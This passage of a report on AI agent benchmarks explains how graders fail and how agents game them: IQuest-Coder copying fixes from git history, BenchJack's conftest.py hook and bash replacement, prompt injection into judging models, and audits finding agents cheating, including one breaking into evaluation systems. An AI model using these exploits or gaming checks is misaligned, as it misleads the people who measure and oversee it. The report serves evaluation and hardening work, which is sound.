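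WebArena, in which agents work on copies of real websites, had a smaller fault of the same kind. The correct reply to its unanswerable questions is "N/A", but the language model that judged these replies also accepted an empty one, so a null agent passed 4.4% of the tasks. The judge also accepted wrong answers. One question asked how long it would take to walk from one university to another and then drive to the airport. The right answer was 63 minutes, but the judge accepted 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults raised scores by up to 5.2 percentage points.

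### Tests that an agent could replace or slip past

An agent could score 100% on OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the work. The tests were on the agent's computer in a password-protected ZIP archive. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests, but not from listing the file names and overwriting the files. An agent could therefore replace each test with a check that 1 equals 1. SWE-Lancer's designers had chosen tests that simulate a user's whole session, partly because those are harder to game, but this gave no protection once an agent could replace the tests. Zhu and colleagues present the problem as a weakness in the harness, not as something a model had exploited in a published evaluation.

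CVE-Bench, built by Zhu and others, measures whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent has to make the application send a request to a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether the server had received a request. Agents passed this part so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. The server was on the same network as the agents, so they could contact it directly without attacking the application. When the researchers blocked direct requests, success rates fell by 10%.

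CVE-Bench also misgraded one attack, which tells a database to pause and infers hidden data from the length of the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, but the command could appear there without ever running. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raised scores by 32.5%.

Weak tests can pass wrong answers even when the agent takes no shortcut. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests for KernelBench, checked them by hand and ran them on the kernels from Sakana's CUDA Engineer. The share of correct kernels was 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench had reported. KernelBench varied the values in its test inputs but not their size or memory layout. It therefore passed one kernel that could read unused memory when there were more parallel threads than numbers to process.

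SWE-bench's tests also passed wrong patches, even on its human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers reviewed the tasks, three per task, but an estimated 5 to 10% still contain errors. *UTBoost* (2025), an earlier paper involving two of the same researchers as the ten-benchmark study, uses a language model to write new tests and flags any patch that behaves differently from the reference solution on them. This exposed 169 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, another subset.

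The harness also misread some test logs because its parser could not handle test names that ran over several lines. Fixing the parser exposed 79 wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified. Together, these corrections lowered the average score by only about 2%, but they changed the positions of 24% of the agents on the leaderboard because the leading agents' scores are so close. OpenAI later stopped using the benchmark after its own audit found many more flawed tests.

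### Correct work marked wrong

Graders that inspect state can also reject correct work. In OSWorld, agents operate ordinary desktop programs, and some of the Chrome browser tasks use live websites. The grader checks results using details of the page's code, such as the internal name of a date field. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. One site had removed a name the grader relied on, so the grader marked a correct search as wrong.

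While 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section were broken, an honest agent could not have scored above 33, or 72%, so any higher score would have been suspicious. According to one test of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, these faults made its Chrome score 28 percentage points too low. That is the most they could have lowered it, since 13 is 28% of 46, so either UI-TARS had done all 13 broken tasks correctly or the figure is an upper limit. The effect on the whole benchmark was smaller, since Chrome is only one section.

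BIRD, a test of translating questions into database queries, rejects some correct answers for a different reason. One question asks for details of the country with the smallest population. If several countries tie, a query could reasonably return all of them or just one, but the grader accepts only what its own query returns.

### IQuest-Coder-V1

Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity. They reported that agents could not reach the correct patches and found no weakness in how the benchmark ran. A score published six months later showed that some versions of the benchmark did have a weakness in how they ran.

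On 1 January 2026, IQuestLab, the AI research division of the Beijing hedge fund Ubiquant, released the IQuest-Coder-V1 family of coding models. The largest have 40 billion parameters, which is small for a leading model. An early review, *IQuest-Coder-V1* (2026), reports that IQuestLab first claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified and then corrected it to 76.2%.

The agent had found the answers in the project's own history. Git, which most developers use to track changes, records every saved version of the code. SWE-bench's software let agents see some versions later than the one they started from, although its maintainers believed it hid them all. An agent could therefore run "git log", find the real fix and copy it. The maintainers corrected this, but IQuestLab had used outdated copies of the test environment. In 24.4% of the traces, the agent had looked up the history and copied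 the answer.

The false score was well below 100%, so it was not suspicious in itself. Readers doubted it because a 40-billion-parameter model appeared to beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and some guessed that the test answers had been in its training data. They could check because IQuestLab had published the traces, and the project's public page, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, still offers a file with the complete set. People who opened the traces found the "git log" commands, and by 4 January the review included the corrected score.

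IQuestLab could have found the problem by reading a few traces. If 24.4% of traces contain copying, the chance of finding none in a random sample of ten is 0.756¹⁰, or about 6%. IQuestLab still deserves credit for publishing the traces, since outsiders would otherwise have had only the model's size as evidence of a problem.

The score fell by less than the amount of copying might suggest. On 500 tasks, it dropped from 81.4% (407 passes) to 76.2% (381 passes), a difference of 26. If there was one trace per task, the agent had copied on 122 tasks. Only 93 tasks failed in the first run, so at least 29 of the copied answers passed, and possibly all 122. These were unearned passes, meaning attempts that got full credit although the trace shows that the agent did not do the intended task. The model probably solved many of the same tasks without copying in the second run, so the fall in the score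 measures how much the leak helped rather than how often the agent used it.

Two months later, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report*, gave the score as 76.2% and did not mention the earlier claim. Their comparison with other models shows why 81.4% had looked so surprising:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
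| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 47.6% |
| IQuest-Coder-V1, 40B Loop-Instruct | 76.2% | 33.0% |

The original claim would have put the model above all the others in the table, but the model was far behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which also tests agents on practical computing work. This gap is a reason to look more closely at the SWE-bench score, but it doesn't prove a leak, because the gap remains after the correction. A developer may have trained a model more on one kind of task than on another.

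The same report lists identical scores on three benchmarks for two versions of the 40-billion-parameter Loop model, Instruct and Thinking, the second of which reasons at length before answering. Both scored 76.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 62.5% on the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web and 73.9% on a test of using software tools. Yet on the original Terminal-Bench they scored 51.3% and 30.0% respectively. Two models that differ so much on one benchmark are unlikely to match to the decimal on three others, so most likely someone copied part of one row of the results into the next.

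Using an up-to-date copy of SWE-bench closes the leak that IQuest's agent used. Cursor, which makes a code editor, later also deleted the project's history before each run and restored it only for grading. Deleting the local history is not enough if the agent can reach the network. While training Qwen3-Coder-Next by reinforcement learning, its developers removed each project's GitHub links, branches and tags, but later in training, agents tried to restore the links or download the history again.

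### A laptop model with a perfect score

*Terminal-Bench* was also used in a deliberate demonstration, described in the security blog series *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters running on a laptop, scored 100% on ten of the benchmark's tasks. The author found the bug before producing the score, by using Claude Opus to search about 13,000 lines of scoring code for a fault, and then produced the perfect score to show that the fault was real.

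The harness decided whether an agent had solved a task in four steps:

1. It ran the tests and copied the text that appeared on the screen.
2. It looked for the heading that introduces the summary of test results.
3. It made a list of the results below that heading.
4. It marked the task as solved if every result on the list was a pass.

If the heading appeared with nothing below it, the list of test results was empty. In Python, as in logic, a statement about every item on an empty list is true, because no item contradicts it. The harness therefore treated a task with no test results as having passed every test. It rejected a task if the list was missing, but did not check whether the list was empty.

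The author made the heading appear without running any tests, and the harness recorded a pass for all ten tasks. The model did write some code, but in a separate folder that the grader did not read, so its work could not have affected the 100% score.

The author found other faults in the code that read the results. The code counted a test as passed if it was skipped or if a developer had marked it as expected to fail. If two tests had the same short name, the code kept only the later result, so a pass could hide an earlier failure.

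An evaluator would have had good reason to doubt the total. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3 Flash has the highest score on the original Terminal-Bench, at 53.8%. A system with that chance of success on each of ten independent tasks would pass all ten about twice in a thousand runs. The ten tasks may have been easier than average, but a model that fits on a laptop would normally do much worse than Gemini.

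Rerunning the agent, a common way to check a leaderboard entry, would have produced 100% again, because the fault was in the harness's scoring. The fault was visible in the saved results, where each of the ten tasks had a pass and an empty list of tests. The author thinks nobody could have exploited the bug unnoticed, because people would question a 9-billion-parameter model that beat the leading ones. That is true of a perfect score, but a stronger model could have used the bug on only a few tasks without being noticed. Harbor, a newer harness from the Terminal-Bench team, uses different scoring code without this bug.

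## Automated attacks on benchmarks to find their flaws, spring 2026

In most of the earlier cases, someone noticed a strange result and worked back to its cause, so a fault went undiscovered until a program exploited it conspicuously. The laptop demonstration started with the discovery of a fault in the scoring code, and the perfect score came afterwards. In spring 2026 several research groups automated this second approach by having AI agents search a benchmark's code for faults and deliberately produce false scores. Such a score is easier to interpret than one found on a leaderboard, because the attacker makes no attempt at the tasks and every point must come from the harness.

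### How BenchJack works

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that takes a coding agent through an audit of a benchmark in three main stages. The agent used was Claude Code.

In the first stage, the agent finds the command that starts an evaluation, the functions that award scores, the files that define the tasks, and the environment in which tested agents run. It then marks each place where the grader takes input that a tested agent can write, such as an answer, a file or a log. It also lists every task by name so later stages can record which tasks each flaw affects.

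In the second stage, the agent checks the code for eight classes of flaw. For each flaw it finds, it cites the file and line, rates the severity and names the affected tasks. Simple search tools help with some classes, for example by finding every place where the grader runs text as code. They are little use for errors of logic, such as a branch that awards credit by default, so the agent also has to read the code.

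In the third stage, the agent writes a script that runs the benchmark and gets the highest score it can without solving any tasks. It revises the script to cover tasks that still fail, then checks it against a set of rules. Wang and colleagues chose to produce a script because a list of alleged flaws is hard to verify, whereas anyone can run the script and look at the score.

An attacker with no restrictions could edit the final report, which would reveal nothing about the benchmark. The rules therefore limit the exploit to what a real agent could do:

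- It must start the benchmark through the official entry point, meaning the command that the documentation gives to users.
- It must not change the benchmark's files before the evaluation starts.
- It must use the benchmark's default agent software or, if there is none, an agent with no more tools than the benchmark's own examples have.
- It may use only information that a model could see during the run and actions that a model could take.
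- It must not depend on a user having set up the benchmark wrongly.

When the benchmark has working agent software, BenchJack replaces the software's language model with a stand-in that returns prewritten replies. The software carries out these replies as if a model had written them. The stand-in resembles a null agent, except that its replies attack the grader.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived the classes from earlier incidents, including o3's exploits and IQuest-Coder's copying. They also turned the classes into a checklist for benchmark designers.

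| Class | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share a computer, its files or a running program. | In SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, the agent can replace the program that runs the tests with one that always reports a pass. |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the correct answers. | NetArena, a benchmark of network management, has 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository. |
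| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as code. | In AgentBench's database tasks, an answer written as a list can contain a command that makes the grader treat every later answer as correct. |
| Prompt injection into a judge | The harness pastes the agent's answer into a judging model's prompt without separating it from the instructions. | An answer in WebArena can state that the rubric requires a verdict of "correct". |
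| Weak string matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right text. | An answer in WebArena that lists every number from 0 to 999, plus "yes" and "no", earns credit on many tasks. |
| Evaluation logic gap | The scoring code can award credit, or avoid recording a failure, without checking the work. | If MLE-bench's grader hits an error, it returns no score, and later code does not count a missing score as a failure. |
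| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written. | FrontierSWE, a set of 17 very long coding tasks, reads the score from a file in a folder that the agent can write to. |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require. | AgentBench's database program runs with administrator rights and can control the container software on the host, so code hidden in an answer could take over the whole machine. |

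The classes overlap. Remote code execution can occur even when the agent and the grader run on different computers, because a submission can carry harmful code to the grader. Excessive permissions rarely produce a false score on their own, but they make the other flaws easier to exploit. Wang and colleagues classify their SWE-bench Verified exploit as an isolation failure, a logic gap and trust in untrusted output at different points in the paper, so the count of flaws in each class is approximate.

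### The configuration file in SWE-bench Verified

Wang and colleagues first built the SWE-bench exploit by hand, and BenchJack later ran a version of it on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It needs only a nine-line file:

1. The agent submits a patch that leaves the bug alone and adds a file called conftest.py to the project's top folder. A patch may create new files, so the harness accepts it.
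2. The harness applies the patch in a container. It then restores the test files that the real fix changed.
3. The harness restores only the files on that list. The agent's file is new and not on the list, so it survives.
4. The harness starts pytest, the program that runs the tests. Pytest automatically loads any file with this name, because projects use such files to customise their tests.
5. The file registers a hook, a function that pytest calls whenever it records a test result. The hook changes each result to "passed" and deletes the error message.
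6. Pytest prints the altered results to a log. The grader searches the log for the names of the required tests, finds a pass beside each one and marks the task as solved.

The grader accepts the results because it checks only the log. A genuine fix and the hook produce the same log lines, and in both cases the lines come from the official test program running the official tests. The mistake is running that program where the agent's files can change how it works. Replacing the whole test directory, as *InfraDev* does, would not remove a file outside it.

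The exploit passed all 500 tasks. That total is above the benchmark's score ceiling, so an evaluator would have reason to reject it even without knowing about the file.

### Ten benchmarks before and after repair

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and built a working exploit for each benchmark. Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, so they ran BenchJack again on the patched versions:

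| Benchmark | Tasks | Falsely passed at first | Falsely passed after one round of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 88 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 5,030 | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 903 | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 369 | 100% | 8% |
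| WebArena | 812 | 100% | 6% |

The first exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including 100% on six. AgentBench was the exception because it has several kinds of task with different graders, and the exploit worked only on the 300 database tasks.

Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. That fits the earlier assumption that broken harnesses tend to produce extreme scores, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident, since BenchJack was searching for ways to get the highest score possible.

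Two of the totals overstate what an ordinary agent could do. In WebArena, the stand-in model also answered the calls meant for the judging model and marked its own answers correct. An ordinary agent could try to persuade the judge but could not reply in its place. On MLE-bench, the exploit downloaded the original contest data from Kaggle, although BenchJack's instructions forbid the agent to download files to cheat.

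Wang and colleagues ran two further rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where the first round had cut the share of tasks open to attack by more than half. After three rounds, that share was below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro and zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, though some may still exist.

### Why patches fail in a shared container

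On SWE-bench Verified, the first patch rejected any submission that created or changed conftest.py or any of several similar files. The next exploit put its code in an ordinary project file and added one line to make the project load that file. When the tests loaded the project, the code read the list of required tests, printed a correctly formatted pass for each and ended the run before any real test began. It worked on 400 of the 500 tasks. Most of the rest came from Django, a web framework whose tests report results in a different format.

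Terminal-Bench's patch fixed the empty-list bug from the laptop demonstration and added a stronger defence. The harness printed a secret random code before and after the test results and ignored any output outside them. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests would run. It replaced bash, the program that runs the test script, with a version that printed a false pass when asked to run the tests. The false pass appeared between the two codes, so the harness accepted it as genuine test output.

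Other patches failed for similar reasons. SkillsBench's patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit padded its files with comments to exceed the limit. NetArena's grader ran the agent's code inside its own process, and the patch restored the grader's functions if that code had altered them. The agent instead altered a library that the grader used to compare networks, so that every comparison returned a match.

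Any check inside the shared container is a file or a running program, so an agent with administrator rights can change it or something it depends on, and the same is true of any check added later. When the agent's code and the grader run in one process, ordinary user rights are enough, because both use the same memory and libraries. Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader read data from a different user, process or container than the agent's. The FrontierSWE result is slightly less clear because the researchers could not get the benchmark's real container images and used nearly empty substitutes, which made some test scripts stop before the patch took effect. They report that the exploit also worked where the patch did run.

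A harness has to separate the agent's code from both the process that produces the results and the process that reads them. The patched SWE-bench Pro read its test logs on the host computer, outside the agent's reach, but the tests that wrote those logs still ran beside the agent's code. BenchJack put its configuration file in a subfolder that the patch did not check, and the logs again contained false passes. The new exploits passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%) and none of the 465 tasks in other languages.

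### Repairs that reject honest work

A repair can also make a task impossible. MLE-bench awards medals by comparing a submission with the scores from the original Kaggle contest. The patch required a score strictly above the gold threshold, which stopped the exploit on one contest where the threshold was 1.0, the maximum. An honest submission with a perfect score would also have missed gold there. Wang and colleagues list this as a patch that worked. Their loop had an attacker and a defender but no agent to solve the tasks honestly, so a fall in false passes doesn't establish that correct work still gets credit.

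Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, added that third agent. They first measured how many tasks an agent could pass by cheating. Three leading models from early 2026 attacked 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work. Each model got the task description and was told to find a shortcut, but could not read the grader's code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A language model separated the cheats from honest solutions. The researchers checked 49 of the tasks by hand and found no mistakes, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

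Many of those tasks had several weaknesses. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages under the right names, others started a dummy process that looked like the display, and others replaced the program that reports resolutions with one that printed the three expected values. Blocking one of these methods would have left the other two available.

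The total depends on how researchers count. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, 2026) reported 331 tasks for an earlier version of the same dataset. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported 409 of 1,860, or 22%. All three versions had 3,632 exploit traces. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figure rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47, probably because many tasks appear in more than one benchmark and the researchers assigned the duplicates differently.

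Zhong, Segal and colleagues repaired tasks using a loop of three agents. A hacker tries to get full credit without doing the task, and a fixer changes the grader to block the hacker's method. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change is kept only if the solver passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The researchers used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, in the loop, but let the hacker read the grader's code. They then tested the repaired graders against stronger models that could not read the code.

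Reading the code helped the hacker find less obvious exploits. On KernelBench, one hacker left its own program alone and slowed the standard program used for comparison by making it do extra matrix multiplications before each timed run. The reported speedup was 93,862x. A stronger model without access to the code did not use this method in any of its 49 attempts. An evaluator could have rejected the score by checking the standard program's running time, which should not change between submissions.

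This loop produced the drop mentioned earlier, from 62% to 0%, in the success rate of published exploits on KernelBench. The success rates of attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 devised themselves also fell to zero, from 76% and 61%. The first version of this result was useless because the final grader also rejected every honest solution. A grader that rejects everything gets a perfect score if researchers measure only resistance to attack. To save money, the researchers had replaced the solver with the benchmark's reference solution, which did not use the standard method for loading a custom kernel. The loop therefore did not detect the problem when the fixer blocked that method. A further repair restored honest pass rates to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude without letting the attacks back in.

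Terminal-Bench was harder to repair, although a real solver took part. Across 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for published exploits and from 39% to 17% for new attacks. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. Repairs that reject legitimate work lower the highest achievable score. In one task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a test that blocked faked results but also rejected some legitimate changes to the model.

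Some tasks cannot have a reliable grader in their present form. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the grader cannot verify whether the agent overwrote the file.

### Moving the grader first

Zeng and colleagues moved the grader to a separate container before starting the loop. Only the files that the agent was supposed to produce crossed over. They repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with a small model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and tested the results with stronger ones. Claude Opus 5 had these success rates:

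| Type of attempt | Original benchmark | Grader in a separate container | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without help | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Attack with published exploits as hints | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| Attack after reading the grader's code | 99% | 96% | 63% |
| Honest attempt | 93% | 94% | 91% |

When Zeng and colleagues ran the full loop without separating the grader, 82% of the attacks with published hints still succeeded, which supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion about shared containers. Honest pass rates barely fell this time, with each repair having to pass a review, a replay of known honest solutions and a new honest attempt. Without these checks, the honest pass rate dropped to 71%.

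Running the tests in a new container doesn't stop every attack, as the third row shows, because a coding grader still has to run the agent's program there, and that program can interfere with the tests. In one task, the hacker disabled the function that the tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote a replacement, and the hacker's program overwrote that too. The fixer then moved the comparison into the tests themselves. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases or ended the run early. Opus 5 could not break the final version of that task in three attempts, but across the whole set it still succeeded in most attacks when it could read the grader's code. An agent in a normal evaluation usually can't read that code, so the first two rows are closer to ordinary use. However, if the benchmark is public and the agent has an open network connection, it can find the code by searching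 online.

### Finding contradictions instead of exploits

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a system that looks mainly for faults that penalise correct work. A language model reads a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment description together and reports any contradictions. A person then decides whether they are real.

The system found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. One task told the agent to use one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution read a different file. Another asked for a list of drugs in a standard chemical notation, but its grader searched for drug names. An agent that followed those instructions would fail, so a pass would be a reason to ask whether the agent had seen the grader. An audit can therefore make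 a high score more suspicious even if it was not designed to detect cheating.

Tu and colleagues ran a more independent test of the system on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had separately revised 17 of the tasks, and the team divided those revisions into 24 issues. Five language models together found 20 of the issues, while the best single model found 13. The run cost less than $15 and produced 383 findings, including duplicates. People had to review the findings that did not match a known issue, which Tu and colleagues report took less than an hour and revealed five more probable faults. Another system, described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), has since audited 168 benchmarks with an agent that can also run the benchmarks' code.

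A benchmark needs both this kind of cross-check and an audit like BenchJack's. The cross-check would probably miss some of BenchJack's best exploits. For example, SWE-bench's instructions, reference solution and tests can agree perfectly while a configuration file changes the results. BenchJack can't be relied on to report impossible tasks, since they don't raise anyone's score.

### Exploitable and exploited

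These attacks show what a benchmark allows, not what happened in any published evaluation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown leading models using the exploits in normal runs, and that some exploits might be hard for a model to devise. Zhong, Segal and colleagues told their agents to cheat, so their 16% figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheat unprompted. Luo and colleagues argue that only the traces of real runs can show which flaws affected scores.

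The objection is correct about ordinary scores. If a system scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified, the existence of the configuration-file exploit is almost no evidence that the score is false. A perfect score is more suspicious, because an exploit that works on every task nearly always produces 100%. In the earlier example with p = 0.99 and 500 tasks, if one submission in 50 (an illustrative figure) used such an exploit on every task, exploits would account for about 76% of the perfect scores. This calculation does not cover cheating on only a few tasks.

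Some of the attacks resemble what models have done without being told to cheat. METR had already seen o3 replace a grader, and IQuest-Coder had copied fixes from a project's history. But the most common loophole on a real leaderboard may be much simpler than BenchJack's exploits. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, the loophole agents used most often was finding solutions on the internet.

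Researchers can plant a loophole in a benchmark to measure how often agents exploit one when it is available. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds hidden solutions or readable tests to 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and records whether agents use them. This method clearly shows whether an agent used the planted loophole, but it counts an agent that cheats in some other way as honest.

Cheating can have very little effect on scores when a benchmark has good isolation. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, uses a separate grader with no network connection and accepts only the files each task asks for. Its developers reviewed all 2,912 attempts by 14 models and set eight scores to zero for exploits. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. Because *OWE-Bench* was designed to resist attack, these figures can't be used to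 estimate the effect of cheating on a benchmark where the agent and the grader share a container.

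## Reading the record of each passing run, mid to late 2026

Automated attacks show which points on a benchmark an agent can get without solving the task. Finding out how many of those points agents got that way in ordinary runs requires reading the traces. A large evaluation produces far more traces than people can read, so from late 2025 evaluators had language models read them and flag suspicious runs. The rates they published range from 0.1% of all runs on one benchmark to 73% of passed tasks on another. Much of that variation comes from differences in what the evaluators counted and what the agents could access.

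### The first log reviews

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They searched only 1,634 transcripts, from three benchmarks, for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had found the benchmark's answer on Hugging Face or in a paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

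Eight cases in 1,634 transcripts is about 0.5%. The true figure could be higher, because Kapoor and colleagues hand-checked only a sample of the transcripts that the reviewing model flagged. They also found a leak that no agent's behavior had caused. One of the official agents for τ-bench came with worked examples that included actual benchmark tasks. They noticed only after paying for the runs, which they had to discard.

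Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published four lower bounds. Besides the 4.8% for crashed servers and the 0.2% for disabled assertions, they found that agents solved Cybench puzzles by looking up the answers online in 0.3% of logs. In 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, agents found the fix in a newer version of the code. According to CAISI, the 0.3% came from only four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and the 0.1% came from two runs by o3. The 0.2% is an average over five models, but all five runs behind it came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks once each, so its own rate was 1%.

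Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing on Cybench, and all of them tried at least once to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, but none succeeded. Several models edited SWE-bench's tests, but the harness restores the tests before grading.

CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of runs contain cheating, a random sample of 100 runs has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and an evaluator would have to read about 1,000 runs to have a 95% chance.

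In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported test results in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. All five models in its hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less. In the most serious case, staff had set up a task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. The same month, an internal OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's production database to cheat on an evaluation, according to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*.

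### Telling 22 models not to cheat

The highest rate on Cybench comes from the security company Dreadnode. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the benchmark's 23 medium-difficulty puzzles. Each model had a command line, Python and tools for searching the web and reading pages. It attempted every puzzle three times: once with no instruction about cheating, once after being told to solve the puzzle legitimately and not look up the solution, and once with a warning that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

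The researchers audited all 1,518 traces. They left 23 out of the results because Grok 4.20 had mostly stopped without doing anything.

| Instruction | Runs | Passes | Passes with signs of cheating | Runs with any attempt to cheat | Runs passed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 210 | 78 (37.1%) | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 483 | 204 | 30 (14.7%) | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cheating means failure | 506 | 185 | 11 (5.9%) | 8.5% | 34.4% |

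Without an instruction, 21 of the 22 models cheated. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, passed no puzzles in that condition. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of attempts, 65.2%, which fell to zero under the warning. Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% throughout.

The warning reduced forbidden web searches but not attempts to find the answer in the agent's own container. Runs with a forbidden search fell from 161 to 25, but runs with container probing rose slightly, from 15 to 20, and seven models that had not probed before began to do so. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

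In a blog post with the same title, Kouremetis (2026) writes that instructions made four models cheat more. The paper attributes these increases to chance, which is the safer reading. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and even when neither run involved cheating, the result changed between conditions 18.9% of the time. A difference of four puzzles or fewer for a single model is therefore weak evidence of a real effect. The fall across all the models, from 78 cheated passes to 11, is far too large to attribute to chance.

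### Why the rates on Cybench differ

CAISI's 0.3% and Dreadnode's 37.1% come from different selections of puzzles in the same benchmark. Part of the gap arises because CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, while Dreadnode's 37.1% is a share of passes. Dividing Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes by all 506 runs gives 15.4%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

The definitions differ too. CAISI counted runs in which the agent had succeeded because of the shortcut, and people confirmed each one. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, even if it found no solution. They cite a third audit, the Meerkat study of April 2026, which found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) had used a published walkthrough or overwritten tests. Meerkat required better evidence that the agent had downloaded the walkthrough.

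Newer models and better tools probably account for much of the rest. CAISI's logs included models as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only o3 and GPT-5 managed to find answers online. They wrote their own download commands, whereas Dreadnode's agents had a search tool. Instructions may also matter. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations discourage cheating by default, and in their own experiment the warning cut cheated passes from 15.4% of runs to 2.2%. Nobody has varied the models, tools and definitions separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

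Calling the 37.1% "cheating" is also open to objection, because nobody had told those agents not to search and the harness had given them a search engine. An agent that uses it may be doing what it thinks the user wants. The pass is still poor evidence of hacking skill, which is what customers and governments want to know about. Kouremetis and colleagues looked for audits of this kind in developers' own reports. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave a pass rate on Cybench of nearly 100% and called the benchmark saturated, but did not mention checking the transcripts for cheating. In Dreadnode's runs without an instruction, the same model passed 20 of the 23 puzzles, and five of those passes showed signs of cheating.

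### How an audit decides that a pass is unearned

Luo and colleagues, at Scale AI, audited 3,810 passing runs from five agent benchmarks. They took each run through four steps:

1. A program scans the trace for commands that read the project's history, connections to outside sites, and use of files that the grader depends on. If the agent read the history, the program compares what it saw with what it submitted.
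2. A language model reads the trace, the scan results, the grader's output and the submission. It assumes that the pass is legitimate unless it finds evidence otherwise.
3. A second model argues the opposite case. If the first verdict was "legitimate", the second model tries to establish a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first verdict was "unearned", it tests whether the evidence holds up.
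4. If the two disagree, a further model decides. This changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

The judges also separate deliberate exploitation from weak grading. They record a violation only if the trace shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. In one violation, the task had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, a long code computed from an image. The agent invented a constant that made its own result start with the same six characters. Another agent's pass was unearned but not a violation. It wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, while the grading rubric required an existing one.

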